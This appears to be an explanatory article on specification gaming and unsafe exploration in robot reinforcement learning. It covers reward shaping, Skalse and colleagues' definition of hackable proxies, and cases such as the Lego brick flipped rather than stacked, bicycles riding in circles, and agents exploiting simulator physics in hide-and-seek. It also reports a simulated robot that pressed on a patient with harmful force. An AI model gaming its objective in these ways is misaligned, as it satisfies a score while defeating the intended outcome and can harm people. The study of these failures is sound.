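# Specification gaming and unsafe exploration in robot learning

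## How robots learn by trial and error, and two ways it goes wrong

Specification gaming and unsafe exploration are two failures of robots that learn by trial and error. In specification gaming, the robot gets a high score without doing the job its designers intended. In unsafe exploration, it damages something, possibly itself, by trying an action in order to learn. Both arise in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a machine tries actions, receives a score for the result, and shifts its behaviour toward whatever scored higher. Engineers use these methods to teach legged robots to walk and robot arms to grasp, tasks where hand-written control rules handle the physics of balance and contact poorly.

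### One robot and its vocabulary

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot with a round body fifteen centimetres across. The robot learns a very simple task, walking back and forth inside a small arena.

At each time step the controlling computer receives 24 numbers: the angle and speed of each of eight joints, six readings of the body's rotation and acceleration, and two numbers that give the target direction relative to the way the robot faces. These numbers stand in for the *state*, the full situation of the robot and its surroundings, which the sensors capture only in part. The *action* is a set of eight target positions, one for the hip and one for the knee of each leg. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action, and learning consists of changing this rule.

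After every step a formula, the *reward function*, produces a number called the *reward*. An overhead camera tracks a marker on the ant's body, and the reward is the distance the body has moved in the target direction since the step before:

r = (current position − previous position) · u

Here u is an arrow of length one that points in the target direction. Sideways movement earns no reward, and backward movement earns a negative one. Once the ant leaves a circle with a radius of 30 centimetres, the arrow points to the centre instead, so the ant has to turn back to earn more reward.

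Training tries to make the *return* large, which is the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below one. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return, and training is a search for a policy with a high J.

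Many tasks are divided into *episodes*, separate attempts that each begin from a similar position. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to find a cube, grasp it and lift it to a goal. Each episode lasted 250 steps, and then a person reset the robot. The ant's task has no episodes. Lupu and colleagues chose the back-and-forth route so that nobody would have to carry the robot back to the start.

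Lupu and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. The simpler one, SARSA(λ), estimates the return that will follow each of eight half-second leg movements in a given situation. It usually picks the movement with the highest estimate, then corrects that estimate using the reward it received. If it always did this, it would never learn that a neglected movement was better, so about a quarter of the time it picks at random. Trying actions to learn from their results is called *exploration*. With SARSA(λ), the ant was walking at two to four centimetres per second after roughly an hour. The second algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, trains one set of networks (the critic) to estimate returns and another network (the actor, which is the policy) to favour actions with high estimates. It began with about four minutes of random movement. The usual setting is two and a half times as long, but they shortened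 it, partly because random actions could damage the robot.

Several early cases of specification gaming come from evolutionary algorithms rather than reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that these algorithms copy candidate controllers with random changes and breed from those that score best on a fitness function, such as the distance a robot walks before it falls. An evolutionary algorithm scores each controller as a whole, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a controller using the rewards that follow its individual actions.

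### Simulation and hardware

Learning to walk in an hour on a real robot is unusually quick. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reports that learning a stable two-legged gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions. On a physical robot, that would mean months of continuous running, with worn parts, bad falls and a person always present to reset the machine. Nearly all research on walking robots therefore trains the policy in a physics simulator and then moves it to the robot, which is called sim-to-real transfer.

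Robots can gather far more experience in simulation than in the physical world. As and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated copies of a four-legged robot in parallel. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 walking policies in simulation, each on the equivalent of about 13 hours of experience. A single physical ant robot would have needed more than three years to gather the same total. A simulated fall damages nothing, and a simulated robot returns to its starting position at once.

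A physical robot lacks these advantages. Each of the ant's trials ran for 80 minutes of real time. When the robot caught its legs in its own cables, the experimenter stopped the trial, untangled it and put it back in the circle. The robot also changed as it learned, because walking wore holes in its feet and dust from the wooden floor altered their grip. A leg broke during one trial and took about ten minutes to repair. These problems occurred even though the robot was built for rough treatment, with motors larger than it needed and joints that cannot drive one leg into another.

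Training in simulation first does not make later training on hardware safe either. Research by As and colleagues found that a policy that worked in simulation can get worse once it continues to learn on the real robot. The critic's estimates fit the simulated physics, so they are too high for some actions on the real robot. The policy shifts toward those actions, which lead the robot into situations that were rare in the critic's training data, where its estimates are even less accurate. In more than a hundred training runs on three kinds of robot, the team kept learning stable by continuing to use older data and updating the policy more slowly than the critic.

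### Two failures with separate causes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it might switch off its own vision or cover the messes with something opaque. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it might make new ones. Amodei and colleagues called this reward hacking, where an easy solution formally satisfies the designer's objective but defeats its purpose. The second problem is unsafe exploration. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet to find out what happens. Here the designer may have written exactly the right objective, but the robot can still cause harm because it does not yet know what its actions will do.

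The cleaning robot is a thought experiment, so it can show that such failures are conceivable but not how common they are. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that reward hacking might not occur in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or might be easy to correct.

The name "specification gaming" has since come into use alongside "reward hacking". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their cases, a robot arm flipped a Lego brick over instead of stacking it. They count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward function, and they attribute the failure to the specification, not the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can make the problem worse, since a weaker one may miss an intricate loophole and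 end up closer to what the designer wanted.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, treat the two names as synonyms and divide the cases by whether the designer must fix the reward function or the environment. In some cases the reward function rewards the wrong thing. In others it is reasonable, but the environment contains a bug or a gap. The Open Ant project had a gap of this sort. It sensibly rewarded forward progress, but the simulated physics let some early policies earn high reward by jittering the feet very fast, which the physical robot could not reproduce. Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two kinds of case is fuzzy, because reward and environment together define the task.

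Unsafe exploration is harm caused by actions a robot takes in order to learn, whether or not the reward is correct. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that common exploration methods do nothing to avoid danger, because they pick actions at random or favor untried ones on the assumption that they will turn out well. They suspected that more sophisticated exploration could be worse than random movement, because a robot that consistently follows one bad plan gets further into trouble.

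Neither failure depends on the other. Dharna and colleagues describe a household robot that earns reward for putting a mug in the sink and a penalty for breaking it. Assume that both numbers are exactly right. A robot that starts with no knowledge of mugs still has to drop one before the penalty can have any effect, and it may drop a good many before the policy changes enough. The correct reward makes the breakage stop eventually. It does not prevent the first breakages, because J(π) rates a finished policy and leaves out whatever the robot destroyed on the way to it. (Constrained Markov decision processes, one of the remedies, give harm a budget of its own.)

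The same robot could instead train in a padded room with plastic mugs, where nothing it tries can do damage. If it is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, it may well learn to push things under the table and into the wrong cabinets, which is useless even though the training was safe.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds this separation into a set of small test environments, grids of at most a hundred cells. Each has a reward that the learning program receives and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. The paper calls a test a specification problem if the two differ, as in the tests for reward gaming, and a robustness problem if they are identical, as in the tests for safe exploration. Two standard learning programs became quite good at collecting the reward, but they did poorly on the hidden score in the specification problems. They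 also struggled to reach the best possible return in the robustness problems, even though the reward there was correct. Grids this small cannot show how often real robots fail in either way, but they do show that correcting the reward does not solve the robustness problems.

Preventing one of these failures can make the other more likely. Training in a simulator protects the hardware, but any error in the simulated physics is a loophole the robot could learn to exploit. Training on the real robot removes those loopholes, as Lupu and colleagues note, but it again risks damage like the worn feet and the broken leg.

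### When a proxy reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave specification gaming its first formal treatment. They separate the *true reward*, which expresses what the designer wants, from the *proxy reward*, which the computer actually calculates. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, A and B, such that A beats B on the proxy and loses to B on the true reward:

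J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) < J_true(B)

They illustrate this with another cleaning robot, in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the proxy gives a point only for a clean attic.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean all three rooms | 1 | 3 |

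Cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning only the other two rooms, but less true reward, so this pair of reward functions is hackable. Cleaning all three rooms is best for the owner, but it earns the same proxy reward as cleaning only the attic, so a robot trained on the proxy gets no extra reward for going downstairs to clean the other two.

If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, the problem disappears. Cleaning the uncounted kitchen can cancel a one-room lead but can't reverse it. So a proxy can omit something and still be unhackable, at least in a world with only eight possible policies.

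Skalse and colleagues proved that if action probabilities can vary slightly in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is how often it takes each action in each state, multiplied by the reward for doing so, summed over all states and actions. Each reward function therefore has a direction in the space of these visit counts in which value rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ, some small step raises the proxy value and lowers the true value, and when the policies fill out the space, one of them lies at the end of that step. A second theorem shows that useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) repairs a small gap in this theorem by requiring that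 the visit counts not all lie on one line. A neural network whose action probabilities vary smoothly is closer to the first case, but the proof for that case assumes finitely many states and actions, and joint angles are continuous.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive, since almost no proxy could pass. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a pair is hackable doesn't tell us whether the trained policy will do good or harm. Skalse and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They noted that a reversal may exist without training ever reaching it, and that the definition also counts harmless reversals, in which a policy scores badly on the proxy and superbly on the true reward. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely. Hackability is therefore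 nearly worthless as a warning sign, because almost every robot's reward would be hackable. It is more useful for stating what a designer would have to rule out to be certain that more training on the proxy can never make the robot worse at its job.

An imperfect simulator can cause the same kind of reversal even when the reward function is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition to simulators, calling one exploitable if one policy beats another in simulation but loses to it in reality. Lupu and colleagues found what looks like an example when they moved ten of their simulated policies to the physical ant. All ten walked in the right direction, but their order changed, and the fastest policy in simulation came sixth. The hardware tests lasted only ten minutes per policy, so chance may explain some of the change.

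## Reward terms that pay for the wrong movement

A reward function can lead to specification gaming even when the simulator's physics and the sensor readings are accurate. The mistake is often in a term that the designer added to help the robot learn. Most hand-written robot rewards add several terms together, because a robot often learns nothing from a reward for the finished task alone. Adding terms that reward the robot before it reaches its goal is called *reward shaping*.

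### Three mistakes in a brick-stacking reward

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and a three-fingered gripper, and the simulation closely matched a real arm in the team's laboratory. The policy received the exact positions of both bricks from the simulator, so it did not have to estimate them from camera images. Each episode lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps of 50 milliseconds.

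The team first tried a *sparse* reward, which was 1 for each step with one brick on top of the other and 0 for every other step. This kind of reward was enough for the arm to learn each half of the task separately, lifting a brick from the table and stacking a brick it already held. It made no progress on the full task, because random movement almost never produces a grasp and then a stack, and until that happens every action gets a reward of 0.

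Popov and colleagues therefore added rewards for the earlier stages:

| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick sits on the second | 1.0 |

Two smoother terms reward progress between stages. The first raises the reward from 0 to 0.125 as the hand approaches the first brick, and the other raises it from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approaches its place on the second brick.

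With rewards only for grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it still did not learn to stack. It learned the full task only when the team added the smooth terms. The finished policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

Popov and colleagues ran into three failures before they arrived at this version. In one, the arm picked up the brick with a grip that made stacking impossible. The grasp term depends on the brick's height, not on how the fingers hold it, so this grip got the same reward as a good one. In another, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it. In the last, it flipped the brick over because the team had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick.

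Krakovna and colleagues explain that the arm flipped the brick because the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. When a brick lies upside down, that face is on top, so the arm could earn the reward without lifting anything. The grasp term in the table is based on the assumption that a brick 3 centimetres up must be in the robot's hand, which is reasonable for the brick as a whole but not for one of its faces. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring, for a proper stack, that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. They add that a designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

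Popov and colleagues list the three failures in a single sentence and show them on video. The study is good evidence that careful designers make such mistakes, but it gives no count, so it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### Why holding the brick can earn more than stacking it

The explanation Popov and colleagues give for the holding failure is that the grasping reward stops before the stacking reward begins. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the robot is holding the brick and 20 steps remain. If it keeps holding, it earns 0.25 a step:

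20 × 0.25 = 5

Now suppose that after letting go it earns nothing for five steps, while the brick settles and the hand moves away. If the stack succeeds, the robot earns 1 a step for the remaining 15 steps. With a probability of success p, its average reward is

15 × p

Letting go is better only if p is greater than one third. A robot that succeeds one time in five earns 3 on average by trying and 5 by not trying.

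As time runs out, letting go is worthwhile only if the probability of a successful stack, p, is higher. With 100 steps left, p must be above about 26 percent. With 10 steps left, it must be above 50 percent. With 6 steps left, letting go is never worthwhile, because even a guaranteed stack earns only 1, while holding earns 1.5.

The smooth term for moving the brick toward its target makes waiting even more attractive. A robot that hovers with the brick just above its place receives nearly 0.5 per step, or about 10 over 20 steps. If nothing else changed, it would then need to succeed two times in three for an attempt to be worthwhile. But hovering there also makes the final movement shorter and easier, which raises p. That may be why the smooth terms helped overall.

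A skilled robot would still do better by stacking. At p = 0.9 it would earn 13.5, compared with 5 for only holding the brick, so a designer who checked just those two policies would find nothing wrong. The problem arises earlier in training, when p is close to zero. The policy learns to hold on to the brick, so it gets little practice at stacking and p stays low. The pair of rewards is hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term, because a policy that always holds the brick scores higher on the proxy reward than one that stacks it one time in five, but lower on the true reward.

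### Shaping terms that cancel around a loop

An older case shows how a shaping term can make the wrong behaviour earn the most reward, even for a perfectly skilled learner. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They call this a real-world problem, but the bicycle was simulated. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the balancing half. The program could turn the handlebars and shift the rider's weight, and its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell. The bicycle fell about 500 times on average before the program could keep it upright for 1,000 seconds.

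Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded the program for riding the bicycle toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The bicycle went in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point. On each lap, the program earned reward while the bicycle approached the goal and received no penalty while it moved away.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example of the problem. A bicycle moves along a row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 in total. The bicycle can repeat this forever, and with no discounting, its total reward eventually exceeds anything it could earn by riding to the goal.

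The paper that Klassen's slides explain contains the standard remedy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer uses a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to every state. It might be the distance to the goal with a minus sign, so that it rises as the robot gets closer. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

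F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that any policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, any other kind of change can make a bad policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

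The reason is easiest to see without discounting, when γ = 1. Suppose the robot goes from A to B to C and back to A. Its extra reward is

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In Klassen's example, a step forward now brings a bonus of 3 and a step back a penalty of 3. Going forward and back again gives a total reward of -2, the same as without the bonus.

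Discounting leaves the argument intact. Over n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Everything in between cancels. If the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks toward zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies cannot change. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, which matters because training seldom finds the best one.

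For the bicycle, the potential can be minus the distance to the goal in metres. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres and a distant goal, half of each lap brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer and the other half takes it about 60 metres farther away. Each lap earned about 60 metres' worth of progress under the original reward, but it earns nothing with the potential because the two halves cancel. The walking ant robot's reward works the same way as long as the target direction stays fixed, so the ant gains nothing by rocking back and forth.

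The same change would also remove the incentive to hold the brick. The potential would be 0.25 while the robot holds the brick and 0 otherwise, again without discounting. Grasping then adds 0.25 to the reward once, and letting go subtracts 0.25. The potential must also be zero once the episode ends, so that a robot still holding the brick loses its 0.25 too. With 20 steps left, holding on gives a total of −0.25 and letting go gives −0.25 + 15p, so stacking is better for any p above zero.

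### What the theorem does not fix

The theorem guarantees that the shaping terms do not change which behavior is optimal under the original reward, but it does not guarantee that the original reward is any good. If a designer's test for a finished stack used the height of the wrong face, flipping the brick would be optimal with or without shaping.

The guarantee for potential-based shaping also concerns the ranking of policies, and has little bearing on how quickly a robot learns or whether it gets to a good policy at all. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that estimate the return after each action, as SARSA(λ) did for the ant robot, adding a potential-based reward leads to the same updates as starting those estimates at values taken from the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess about which states are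 good. Experience can correct a bad guess, but the correction takes time.

Ng, Harada and Russell reported that a potential based on a good estimate can greatly reduce learning time. In one of their tests, a program had to cross a grid in which each move went in the intended direction only 80 percent of the time. Their potential was the negative of the estimated number of steps remaining. Results on robots with many joints are less impressive. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared ordinary shaping with potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. The potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling, however, so a poorly chosen weight is less likely to cause problems.

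The designer also has to supply the potential, a difficulty that *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) addresses. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the best return possible from each state, which would make the rest of the learning easy. But anyone who knew those values would already have solved the task. The distance to the goal is a fair substitute in a grid, but stacking bricks requires a number that reflects how good a grip is, and a good grip is one of the things the robot is supposed to discover.

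Some useful terms cannot take this form. A penalty for using energy depends on the action, and a robot that walks in a loop should still be penalized for the energy it used. Designers add such terms to change which policy is best, so they cannot rely on the theorem when choosing the weights.

Popov and colleagues tested a way to avoid shaping by keeping the sparse reward and changing where episodes began. A controller that could already stack bricks performed the task for a random number of steps, and then the learning robot took over. Some episodes therefore started just before success, where random movement had a fair chance of completing the stack. All the training runs produced reliable policies within a million steps, about a tenth of the number needed with the shaped reward. However, this method requires a controller or a human demonstrator that can already do the task. When episodes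 started from only two kinds of position, with the brick on the table or already in the hand, the sparse reward still failed.

### When the main objective is at fault

In several well-known cases, the designer added no shaping terms, and the main measure of success was itself wrong. Lehman and colleagues include two such cases from simulated evolution, and the original researcher in each case is a co-author of the paper.

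In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like movements. Instead the creatures became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over, and some turned somersaults to keep moving. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse and settle before he began to measure. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, he also points to a reel of outtakes that show other "methods of cheating". Some of his swimmers gained speed by twitching, which exploited an error in the simulated physics. Falling required no such error, because tall objects also pick up speed as they fall in the real world.

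Peter Krcah later bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally a creature evolved into a tall tower and scored well by standing still. Krcah then changed the measure to the height of the block that started lowest. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better than before. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and they kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

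Krcah's second measure has the same flaw as the Lego reward. Both track one fixed part of an object and don't account for the object turning over. Measuring whichever part is lowest at each moment would have avoided this, because the measure would then have included the falling head.

Designers often multiply reward terms so that a robot can't collect one while neglecting another, but this creates new loopholes. *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for the robot simulator Isaac Lab, trains small simulated wheeled robots to drive in a commanded direction. The reward is the robot's forward speed multiplied by a number for how well its heading matches the command. A robot that faces away from the target and drives in reverse has a negative speed and a negative match, so their product is positive. The robots learned to reverse whenever the command pointed behind them. The tutorial says this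 might be desirable, which is fair because the robot still reaches its target. Whether it counts as a failure depends on what the designer intended, which the reward did not fully specify.

In another often-repeated story, a robot arm that had to slide a block across a table to a target moved the table instead. The story is an anecdote about a simulated arm, so it is weak evidence, but the kind of reward that would allow this behaviour is common. The Farama Foundation, which maintains widely used training environments, documents a simulated block-pushing task with two versions of the reward. One is the negative of the distance between the block and the target, and the other depends only on whether that distance is below five centimetres. Neither includes anything about the table, so if the table could slide, dragging it would get the same reward as pushing the block.

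Only one of these cases involved a physical robot. Vamplew (2004) ran the learning algorithm Sarsa on board a robot built from a Lego kit, which attempted two tasks with differing results (*Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*). Lists of specification gaming usually describe this robot as staying on its path by going back and forth, without ever following it to the end. The paper's abstract confirms the physical robot and the algorithm but does not mention that behaviour, so the details are less certain than those of the simulated cases.

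### Rewards written by language models

Designers have long known that partial rewards are risky. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* (2018) introduced a set of simulated arm and hand tasks with sparse rewards as the default, and encouraged researchers to use them because they were more realistic for robotics. But sparse rewards are still hard to learn from, and in practice people find a workable reward by trial and error. They write one, train a policy, look at what it does and revise the formula.

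Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to carry out this loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by a team at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares the methods and gives a typical example. A language model was given information about a simulated environment and a task in which an arm presses a button. It wrote eight reward functions in code, and a separate policy trained on each for a million steps. The policies' success rates ranged from 0 to 89 percent. The system kept the best reward function and gave the language model figures on how each term had changed during training, and the language model then wrote an improved version.

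The search as a whole looks for the reward function R that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of F(A(R))

Here A(R) is the policy that results from training on R, and F is a score for how well that policy does the task. Because F is separate from R, the search should catch many shaping mistakes, provided that F measures the right thing. For example, if F for the Lego task were the share of episodes that end with a proper stack, a reward that taught the arm to hold or flip the brick instead of stacking it would score zero, and the search would discard it.

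In most of these methods, F is a benchmark score, which is often itself a reward function that an earlier researcher wrote by hand. By that standard, machine-written rewards typically do far better than human-written ones. Like human-written rewards, most are weighted sums of terms, as in the brick-stacking study, and later rounds of revision mainly adjust the weights. The team suspects that this is why extra rounds bring less and less improvement. Elaborate search procedures didn't help much either. Only four of the 30 design choices the team tested clearly improved the results.

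To find out whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers watched videos of the trained policies and rated them separately on whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so in the way a person would expect. On a set of simple arm tasks, such as pressing buttons and opening drawers, the completion ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score. The correlation was 0.36 for robots that assist simulated patients and 0.26 for simulated humanoids.

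Some of the humanoids had learned to flail their limbs frantically. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and two raters from the research team judged all 9 unnatural. That is a small study, but the researchers added a check that depends much less on taste. They wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the learned policies, so the fault lies in the hand-written reward and not just in an oddity of training.

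A more worrying failure occurred in the assistance tasks. A simulated robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's separate score for patient preferences reflected the problem, but the search did not optimize for it.

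These results do not settle whether machine-written rewards go wrong more often than hand-written ones. They do suggest where automation is likely to help. It can find good partial rewards when success is easy to define, as it is for a pressed button or a stacked brick. When success depends on how the robot moves, the search inherits whatever is missing from the score and optimizes it harder than a person adjusting weights by hand would. The team expects the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as the methods improve, unless natural behaviour becomes part of the objective. (Some methods already replace the benchmark score with a model that rates images of the robot, which brings in the errors of that judge.)

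Putting natural behaviour into the objective will be difficult because people do not fully agree on what it is. The two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 for whether a robot had completed its task, but only 0.54 for how naturally it behaved. The humanoids were the easiest to rate for naturalness, with 70 of 73 ratings at zero.

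## Exploiting errors in the physics simulation

A robot can also collect unearned reward under a sound reward function if the simulation breaks the laws of physics. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any error that leaks energy into a simulation, even rounding errors. Such leaks come from the way a simulator advances time.

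### Where false energy comes from

A physics simulator stores the position and velocity of every body and advances them in short jumps called *time steps*, often a few thousandths of a second long. A typical simulator repeats this cycle:

1. Add up the forces on each body from gravity, motors and contacts.
2. Update the velocity: new velocity = old velocity + (force ÷ mass) × time step.
3. Update the position: new position = old position + new velocity × time step.
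4. Check whether any bodies now overlap.
5. Work out how hard to push overlapping bodies apart. This is the job of the *contact solver*.

Real forces change continuously, but the simulator holds each force constant for a whole step. The second and third stages, known as numerical integration, therefore only approximate the true motion. The simplest version, the Euler method, uses the old velocity in the third stage instead of the new one. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, this multiplies the energy at every step by

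1 + (ωΔt)²

where Δt is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a weight that bounces once every two seconds gains about 0.1 percent more energy per step. A weight that bounces five times a second gains about 10 percent per step, and these gains compound. Moving ten times as fast makes the error a hundred times larger.

Contacts add a separate error. The simulator looks for overlap only once per step, so a body can be deep inside another before anything resists it. Suppose that a 1 kg body falls at 2 m/s onto a floor that acts like a stiff spring, with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre. The body carries 2 joules of energy:

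½ × 1 × 2² = 2 J

A real body would sink 6.3 millimetres, at which point the floor would have absorbed all 2 joules. In the simulator, the body may be just above the floor at the end of one step. With a step of 0.01 seconds, it is 2 centimetres deep at the next check, and the floor now stores

½ × 100,000 × 0.02² = 20 J

The body has not slowed down yet, so it still has its 2 joules of kinetic energy. The simulator then applies the floor's force of 2,000 newtons for a full step, although a real spring would push less as the body rose. That changes the body's velocity by 20 m/s, so it leaves the floor at 18 m/s.

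| | Step of 0.01 s | Step of 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|
| Depth when the simulator detects the overlap | 2 cm | 2 mm |
| Energy stored in the floor at that moment | 20 J | 0.2 J |
| Speed after the bounce (2 m/s is correct) | 18 m/s | 2.01 m/s |

Making the time step ten times shorter cuts the stored energy to a hundredth, but the simulator then needs ten times as many steps to cover the same time. Designers who want fast training therefore have a reason to choose the longest step that looks stable in ordinary motion, even though a learning algorithm also tries unusual motions.

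Simulators also differ in how they remove an overlap. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two widely used physics engines. MuJoCo treats contact as soft and removes an overlap over several steps. PhysX pushes the bodies apart within a single step, up to a maximum speed the user can set. Removing a 20-millimetre overlap in one 4-millisecond step requires a speed of 5 m/s.

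### Creatures and agents that used the errors

Lehman and colleagues explain that Sims's simulator first used a simple Euler method for integration, which worked well for typical motion. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the accumulated integration errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. His jumping creatures exploited a bug in the collision code. When the corners of two of their own body parts touched in a certain way, the simulator threw them into the air. Sims fixed both problems, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Lehman and colleagues do not describe the fixes, but the usual fix for an integration error is a shorter time step or a method that samples the forces several times within each step.

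*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) describes soft robots made of small cells, whose bodies were evolved in simulation. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. Evolution produced bodies with only a few cells. The long steps let the bottom cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the correcting force pushed them back up, as in the example of the spring-like floor. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team responded by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum body size and adjusting the calculation of the time step.

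Controllers can also exploit numeric overflow. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced forces so large that the stored value overflowed to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed both.

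Agents trained with reinforcement learning find similar loopholes. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The players were simulated spheres that could move, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders earned −1 if a seeker could see any of them and 1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. This reward is a fair description of the game and includes nothing for using objects.

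Several of the strategies that emerged depended on flaws in the simulated world:

- **Running away.** The first play area had no boundary, so hiders grabbed a wall and ran backward behind it forever, as Dharna and colleagues recount. The team added walls and a penalty, which in the published version is −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square.
- **Removing ramps.** Hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, and the contact solver let it pass through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.
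- **Launching off ramps.** Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and shot upward, according to Packt Hub's summary of the work.
- **Box surfing.** After about 380 million episodes, seekers learned to climb onto a box, grab it and ride it to the hiders' shelter.

Box surfing, which is not really a contact error, was possible because players could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. A player standing on a box could therefore pull the box along. The paper describes no fix for this. The hiders learned to counter it by locking every box before building their shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues left building environments without such loopholes to future research.

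These accounts show that exploits also occur outside evolutionary algorithms and crude early simulators. They don't show how often, because Lehman and colleagues and Dharna and colleagues both deliberately collected surprising cases. OpenAI, where the hide-and-seek team worked, wrote that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways.

### When the error counts against the policy

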